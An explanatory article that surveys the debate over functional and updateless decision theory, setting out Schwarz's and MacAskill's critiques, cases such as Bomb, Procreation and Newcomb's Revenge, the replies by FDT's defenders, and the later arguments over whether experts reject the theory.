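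MacAskill tests prior-optimality with a choice of sandwiches. An agent used to expect that she would prefer avocado to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He thinks that, judged by her prior beliefs, she should choose avocado, which would be absurd. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what the agent learns. Judged by her prior beliefs, the best policy is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer, so she eats hummus. Judging by the prior gives a different result from ordinary learning only when something else, such as a prediction, depends on how she would respond to what she learns.

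### Agents who care only about themselves

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, thinks that one version of Bomb works as an objection to it, at least as a theory for human beings. But MacAskill does not say whether the simulated agent also sees a bomb. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, she takes it, and the predictor leaves out the bomb. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made a very rare mistake. Under UDT, she should pay the $100, which is also MacAskill's verdict.

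If the simulated agent sees a bomb too, the real agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she can reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, because she will cease to exist as soon as she has made it. If she is real, taking Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right. UDT cannot recommend Right on these grounds because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, without marking which person in them is "me". In effect, it requires her to care about her copies.

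A commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to taking Left before she opened her eyes. Wei Dai agreed, but pointed out that she has not bound herself, and he did not know how to answer her unless her kind of selfishness is somehow a mistake. In a later comment on *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, he called this a big open problem. He is not satisfied with simply using CDT, because a selfish person who could modify herself would have a reason to give up both CDT and her selfish values. He worries less about AI systems, since he sees no sense in giving them such values.

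This concession helps MacAskill only if the agent has a particular kind of preference, but many people seem to have it. It also explains why dxu's reply did not persuade Schwarz. According to dxu, someone who refuses a blackmailer is very likely a hypothetical version of herself, whose refusal protects the real one. Schwarz says he is sure that he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

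### Procreation

Schwarz's other example involves a choice made by the agent's father, rather than a prediction about the agent as in Blackmail and Bomb. The agent knows that having children would make her miserable, but she would rather exist miserably than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably have had none and she would not exist, so FDT tells her to have children. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives in this case than followers of CDT, who remain childless.

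Heighn values a childless life at $1,000,000, a life with children at $100,000 and never existing at $0, and assumes that the father's choice matches the agent's 99% of the time if she follows FDT. She then expects 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000 from having children and 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 from not having them. A follower of CDT takes her existence for granted, compares $100,000 with $1,000,000, and has no children.

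Heighn objects that the followers of FDT and CDT face different problems, because only the follower of FDT shares a decision procedure with her father. In a revised version, Procreation*, the father used the same procedure as his child. Followers of FDT then have children and live miserably, while followers of CDT almost certainly never exist. But as a commenter told Heighn, anyone making the choice already exists. FDT does better in Procreation* only if we count the people who were never born, and Schwarz sees no reason for an agent to count them when deciding.

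Schwarz later added a link to a similar case he had worked out with a commenter called D. Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that before paying, she had worked out that FDT would advise him to return the $9, and that this amused her enough to pay $20 instead of $10. A follower of FDT returns the $9, because ending up with $11 is better than $10, while a follower of CDT keeps the full $20. Alice examined the theory and not Fred, so she would have paid him $20 whichever theory he followed. In both cases, the follower of CDT benefits from somebody else's use of FDT or interest in it. Heighn can reasonably call the comparison lopsided, but the follower of FDT could have kept the money too.

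Other critics called Procreation inconsistent. A commenter named artifax argued in 2019 that if every generation reasoned this way, the first ancestor would have had no such reason to have children, so none of the descendants would exist. James argued in 2022 that the father in the example had no reason to have children, because his own existence did not depend on his choice. Schwarz answered that he had written only that the agent has *reason to believe* that her father faced the same choice, and she could be wrong. CDT and EDT can handle the case without paradox, and Schwarz said he would accept correction from anyone who applied FDT to it properly instead of making "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement". His answer removes the contradiction, but the example still works only if she thinks it fairly likely that her father had a similar reason, perhaps involving his own father.

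### Whose followers get more

Schwarz and MacAskill both say that whether FDT's followers end up with more depends on how we measure it. Schwarz points out that followers of CDT do better if we hold the situation fixed. In front of two full transparent boxes, they take $1,000 more than followers of FDT. A blackmailed CDT follower loses $1, while a blackmailed FDT follower faces ruin.

Followers of FDT do better if we also count the situations that agents avoid or get into because of their dispositions. Schwarz accepts that this is a sensible measure. An engineer would want to know it before building an agent, and he grants that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes with FDT in a world like ours. He thinks a somewhat better test is how a theory does across a wide range of decision problems, however they arose. He expects selfish followers of CDT to do better on that test,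 but admits he cannot prove it is the better one.

MacAskill distinguishes what makes an act right from the procedure a person should use to choose acts. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are accounts of which acts are right. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to be asking which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over her life, and MacAskill thinks it odd to treat the answer as a rival to CDT.

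He also doesn't think that the answer would be FDT. The best procedure depends on the world, and nobody should want a daughter to follow FDT where people burn its followers at the stake. Any usable procedure would also consist largely of rough rules, since a human brain cannot calculate the expected utility of every possible act. His example of a gene that causes cancer is less convincing. He says he would hope that his daughter followed EDT if she might have the gene, but a commenter replied that she would already have it or not, so the theory she followed could not affect whether she had it.

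Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT's followers do better in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means that behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that different behaviour would have led to a different outcome, followers of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. Schwarz vaguely sees another reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT. MacAskill likewise says the argument begs the question, because the theories already disagree about which act has the higher expected utility.

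Demski agrees that the 2017 paper "dropped the ball" on fairness. He would replace the term with a formal setting, the single-player games for which UDT is well defined. In such a game, a player's payoff can depend on her choices but not on the theory behind them. UDT picks the best strategy for the whole game, while CDT also requires the strategy to be best from each later point onward. In this setting, the claim that UDT gets the most utility is precise, and it is true as judged by the prior beliefs that define the game. This does not show that an agent should still care about those beliefs after learning more, which MacAskill disputes.

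Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes and options are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the *original* problem, and left it empty if she thinks the agent would take only one. Everybody should take both boxes here. If the demon predicts correctly, people who do so get $1,000 if they would one-box in the original problem and $1,001,000 if they would two-box.

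Schwarz sees no reason to call Newcomb's Revenge less fair than Newcomb's problem, since the demon in each rewards people for a disposition. The 2017 definition of fairness does distinguish them, because the reward in Newcomb's Revenge depends on behaviour in a different problem. But that distinction doesn't help someone work out which disposition will make her richer, because the answer depends on how often she will meet each kind of demon. A commenter argued in 2023 that people constantly decide whether to trust one another, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that problems like Newcomb's may seem common only because we assume that people want nothing but money or shorter prison sentences, when they also care about others, their integrity and their reputation.

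### Two ways to keep CDT

This reply is also the basis of Schwarz's alternative to FDT. He would change what the agent wants rather than the decision theory. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose one twin, Twinky, cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own. If the clone stays silent, Twinky's silence means two years in total and her confession means ten. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. CDT therefore favours silence. Similarly, if Donald is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down than pay, CDT favours refusing, and Stormy has no reason to blackmail him.

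Heighn compares this to fixing a bad chess program by declaring the opening position a win. The selfish version of the problem remains unsolved. Schwarz also needs a different adjustment for each case, since concern for others would not make Donald refuse. This is not a serious objection to Schwarz, because he thinks that selfish twins should confess. He is answering the argument that evolution, or a sensible engineer, would favour agents like FDT's followers. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the agents cooperate because of their values or because of their decision theory. His agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he says that problem practically never arises.

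MacAskill doesn't change the agent's values, but he applies CDT to characters and rules as well as acts. Under this view, which he calls global CDT, the right act, character or rule is whichever has the best expected consequences. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because others can tell what sort of person she is. He treats blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker similarly. For MacAskill, Donald acts irrationally when he refuses to pay, but from a disposition that it was rational to have, unlike Schwarz's proud Donald, whose refusal is itself rational. Schwarz comes closer to MacAskill's view when he considers agents who can bind themselves in advance. He says such an agent might one-box, but she would be carrying out a plan rather than making a decision.

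Demski finds it odd that MacAskill goes as far as global CDT and still sees no sense in which FDT does better. Global CDT can also assess an algorithm's output for a given input. In Bomb, returning "Left" has the better expected consequences, because the same output also determines what the predictor's simulation does.

Demski also thinks that the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should lead to the best acts. He repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's point that followers of CDT would often replace their own theory if they could, and says that followers of both CDT and EDT would often choose FDT. MacAskill can accept this, since he already allows that CDT may recommend becoming someone who performs acts that CDT condemns. He only has to deny that the correct theory of right action must also be the best one to follow, as he does when he says that someone who learns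 that utilitarianism is true can become a worse utilitarian.

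## How the two critiques came to be cited together

MacAskill linked to Schwarz's critique in 2019, but FDT's defenders at first answered the two critiques separately. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who opposes the theory, cited them together in 2023 and again in June 2026, and the replies to him addressed both.

### Separate replies

The LessWrong user dxu answered Schwarz in January 2019, months before MacAskill's critique appeared. dxu thought Schwarz was unknowingly assuming that how someone got into a situation is irrelevant to what she should do in it. According to dxu, mainstream philosophers are "nearly incapable" of seeing that they make this assumption. dxu described a predictor who works out how a chess game between the reader and Garry Kasparov would go, and pays the reader $500 if the reader would win. The payment depends on the game's result even though nobody plays it.

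One reader thought it premature to blame philosophers' rigidity. dxu's defence of refusing a blackmailer requires the victim to doubt whether she exists, an idea the 2017 paper never states or defends. Schwarz's 2020 answer also counts against dxu's diagnosis, because he considered that assumption and said he accepted it. A commenter later pointed MacAskill's readers to dxu's reply as well.

Heighn replied to MacAskill on 12 November 2021 and to Schwarz on 5 January 2022, and returned to Bomb that February. The reply to MacAskill drew 221 comments and the reply to Schwarz nine. Heighn went through MacAskill's objections one by one, including the one about calculators. Heighn argued that the two calculators run different algorithms that depend on the same function, and that the foreign one only adds a step. This assumes there is a fact about which function a machine computes, which MacAskill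 denies. In the reply to Schwarz, Heighn discussed only the examples and the question of who does better. Heighn skipped the complaints from the referee's report, including Schwarz's doubts about supposing the impossible, as irrelevant to the post.

Schwarz had called FDT's advice "insane" in all his cases. He wrote back that this was too strong for the twin prisoner's dilemma, which he finds tricky, though he still thinks the twins should confess. He kept the word for the other cases.

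### Expert witnesses against Yudkowsky

Bentham's Bulldog published *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* in August 2023. He wanted people to stop deferring to Yudkowsky, whom he had once admired, and argued that Yudkowsky was badly mistaken about whether consciousness is physical, about decision theory, and about whether animals are conscious. He admitted that he knew much less about decision theory than about consciousness and was mostly quoting people who knew more, namely Schwarz and MacAskill. He took Blackmail and Procreation from Schwarz, and Guaranteed Payoffs and Bomb from MacAskill. He gave only a sentence to MacAskill's charge that FDT is indeterminate.

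Yudkowsky replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post also appeared, but he did not discuss decision theory or mention either philosopher. He answered one point about the brain's energy use and another about consciousness, then declined to go through the rest because the post had opened with personal attacks before giving any arguments for them. He invited readers to infer that the remaining sections were no better.

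Other people did argue about FDT. Bentham's Bulldog asked them to imagine a demon who creates only people it expects to cut off their own legs, and asked whether someone who already exists has any reason to do it. One commenter said he would cut off his legs, and thought there was an even stronger case for resolving to follow FDT before meeting any such demon. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that anyone who can bind herself in this way should do so. But he insisted that once she exists, she has most reason to keep her legs, and that decision theory is about what she should do at that point.

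In the same discussion, he called FDT the weakest of his three examples. He was about 95% confident that the theory was wrong, compared with 99.9% for the other two. He also said that its errors would probably not have been obvious to him without MacAskill and Schwarz, so his verdict is not independent of theirs.

### The 2026 round

Bentham's Bulldog returned to the subject on 29 June 2026 in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He again referred readers to both pieces, and he considers Schwarz and MacAskill better at decision theory than he is. His main complaint this time was that FDT gives no advice. He quoted Schwarz on whether CDT also requires impossible suppositions, a passage from the complaints that Heighn had skipped. He also quoted MacAskill on the calculators and the US economy, as well as on Bomb. He left out Procreation and added examples of his own.

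In one case, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate wakes only the people she predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. Let *W* be the value of waking and *L* the cost of losing the leg. Someone disposed to cut it off expects 0.999 × (*W* − *L*), and someone disposed to keep it expects 0.001 × *W*. Under FDT, someone who wakes should therefore cut off the leg unless losing it is almost as bad as never waking. Bentham's Bulldog objects that this person is already awake, so cutting off the leg cannot make waking any more likely. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of $1,000. The leg makes FDT's advice harder to accept, but a defender who would pay the driver in Parfit's case already has an answer to the objection.

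He also describes a paradox. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to her until now, and who defects. It seems she should defect too. But if she defects, the two have behaved identically, which suggests that they run the same algorithm, so she should cooperate. If she cooperates, they have behaved differently and apparently run different algorithms, so she should defect. To get this paradox, he has to ask what she has most reason to do given all the facts, including those she doesn't know. FDT starts from the agent's beliefs, and an agent who has no idea what her double did can cooperate.

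Two defenders responded within ten days. One proposed pragmatic FDT, meant to avoid the pitfalls MacAskill and Schwarz identify, and compared Bomb to ransomware. A criminal tries to predict which companies will pay, because attacking one that won't would lose him money. A company that never pays usually escapes attack, but suffers badly when the criminal predicts wrongly. On this account, the critics judge the company's choice after the mistake, while the defenders judge its policy of never paying. Game theorists have long argued over whether to honour a commitment after it stops being beneficial, and the defender who proposed pragmatic FDT doubts that appealing to the word "rational" can settle the matter.

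### Commitment theory

"Commitment theory", another defense of FDT, cites MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog as people who think Bomb refutes FDT, and Schwarz as someone who calls this kind of advice "insane". Schwarz was writing about his own cases, months before MacAskill published Bomb. "Commitment theory" says both sides have taken their positions and refuse to move.

The proposal starts from their agreement that if a blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay, an agent who can bind herself in advance to refuse should do so. There are many situations of this kind, and she cannot foresee them all, so the author suggests a single "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand.

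Someone who has made this commitment refuses the blackmailer and pays the driver in the desert. In Bomb, she takes Left, because that is what she would have committed to before seeing the boxes. The author imagines her weeping and reaching for the other box before deciding she cannot betray her past self. She need not think her choice is rational. On this view, decision theory is about which choices are rational, while commitment theory is about how people should bind their future selves to be irrational. Whether anyone could keep such a commitment with her life at stake is a question for psychology.

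This gives the two philosophers most of what they asked for. MacAskill already holds that it can be right to become someone who will act wrongly, and Schwarz holds that an agent who has bound herself is carrying out a plan. The author thinks MacAskill's global CDT still falls short in a case called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for money. If it lands heads, he pays her a larger sum, but only if he predicted that she would pay on tails. Suppose the coin lands tails and this result was fixed all along, so that heads was never possible. An agent who knows this and then asks which disposition has the best consequences will ignore heads and refuse to pay, while an agent who made the great commitment beforehand will pay.

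The author claims that commitment theory gives the same practical advice as FDT, but this holds only for people who have made the commitment. Under FDT, everyone in front of the bomb should take Left, even someone who has never heard of the theory. Commitment theory gives that person no reason to take Left and burn. The author answers that almost nobody has to worry about predictions made before they commit, since hardly any predictor could model their earlier self closely enough. That may be true in ordinary life, but it doesn't help with thought experiments that stipulate such a predictor.

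The author doesn't prefer this way of presenting FDT and believes that it "ultimately fails", because nobody can avoid metaphysics. Anyone who wants to show that taking Left is the *correct* decision has to face questions about changing the past, alternate realities and whether computations exist independently of the machines that run them. The author thinks LessWrong's views on these questions are much closer to the truth, and offers commitment theory to make FDT's advice less repellent to people who reject those views. Little of it is new, as the author says. Under the philosopher Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, people should do what they would have bound themselves to do, which seems to lead to the same advice. But Meacham presents it as a theory of rational choice, so it implies that burning to death is rational.

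### Who counts as an expert

Bentham's Bulldog, who posts on LessWrong as omnizoid, also relies on the two philosophers as evidence of what experts think. In 2023 he wrote that he knew of no academic decision theorist who accepted FDT, and that people familiar with the subject laughed at it. Heighn replied in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that these people "should write up a critique". Bentham's Bulldog answered in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that some of them had. His example was MacAskill, who had said at the start of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that he was not much of a decision theorist.

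Another commenter asked which experts he had consulted. He named Schwarz, MacAskill and a friend who was studying for a doctorate. The commenter pointed out that only Schwarz was both a specialist and someone whose views others could check. Schwarz had been willing to see the paper published after further revision.

In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog wrote that FDT had only one academic adherent, the philosopher Ben Levinstein. He corrected the number to zero after learning that Levinstein does not accept the theory. The mistake was understandable, because Levinstein and Soares (2020) had presented FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals. They argue that EDT and CDT both face counterexamples and that FDT solves them all. In one of the cases, the best act is "causally dominated", meaning that some other act would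 do better whatever the facts outside the agent's causal control. They called the counterexamples to EDT and CDT "fatal" in their manuscript, but the published abstract does not use that word.

The paper's publication shows that the editors of a leading journal thought FDT worth their readers' time. It does not show that the referees believed the theory, or apparently even that both authors did. A commenter with a doctorate in philosophy argued in 2023 that publication there took FDT "well out of the crank zone". He thought the most notable thing about Schwarz's post was that such a well-qualified philosopher believed two people without philosophical training might have written a publishable paper. Bentham's Bulldog was less impressed, since another reviewer may have rejected that paper outright.

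Some defenders appeal to experts of their own. One commenter listed mathematically trained researchers, including Wei Dai and Demski, who had studied these theories for years and still found them compelling. The commenter doubted that all of them had missed an easy refutation. Others replied that such people already shared much of Yudkowsky's outlook before they began studying the theories. In 2026, another commenter objected to counting only academics. This commenter said, without giving names or figures, that many accomplished philosophers now work at AI companies or independent research organisations, and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT.

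Academics also disagree more about some of FDT's answers than about the theory itself. Bentham's Bulldog himself cited a 2020 survey in which about three quarters of decision theorists took both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about a fifth took one. The writer who proposed pragmatic FDT, "just barely" a published academic decision theorist, asked to be counted as a supporter and added that game theorists have studied similar forms of cooperation for years. In their models, players submit programs that can read each other's code, and some of these programs cooperate with others that are not exact copies of themselves. None of the researchers named is an adherent of FDT.

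Bentham's Bulldog argues that a consensus deserves trust when experts write papers explaining why a view is wrong, and that philosophers have more or less done this with FDT. But the two explanations he recommends are a blog post by Schwarz and a forum post that MacAskill wrote quickly and apologised for. They show that two able philosophers have examined and rejected FDT, but they don't establish his claim that the rest of the profession has studied it "at length". Many decision theorists may never have looked at it.

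Schwarz had a more ordinary explanation for the theory's poor reception, which was that Yudkowsky and Soares had written a paper specialists would find hard to take seriously. He complained, for example, that they ignored almost all of the many detailed versions of CDT in favour of Pearl's "comparatively sketchy" one. He also objected to their constant talk of FDT "outperforming" its rivals.

Someone who has worked on UDT makes a similar criticism in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, suggesting that MIRI "perhaps mispositioned" FDT as a clear advance and might have interested more philosophers by presenting this line of thought as a source of new problems. In one such problem, most people in a population follow UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell who follows which. Pairs of strangers play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. UDT followers cooperate because most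 of the people they might meet reason as they do. CDT followers defect, usually against someone who cooperates, and do better than everyone else.
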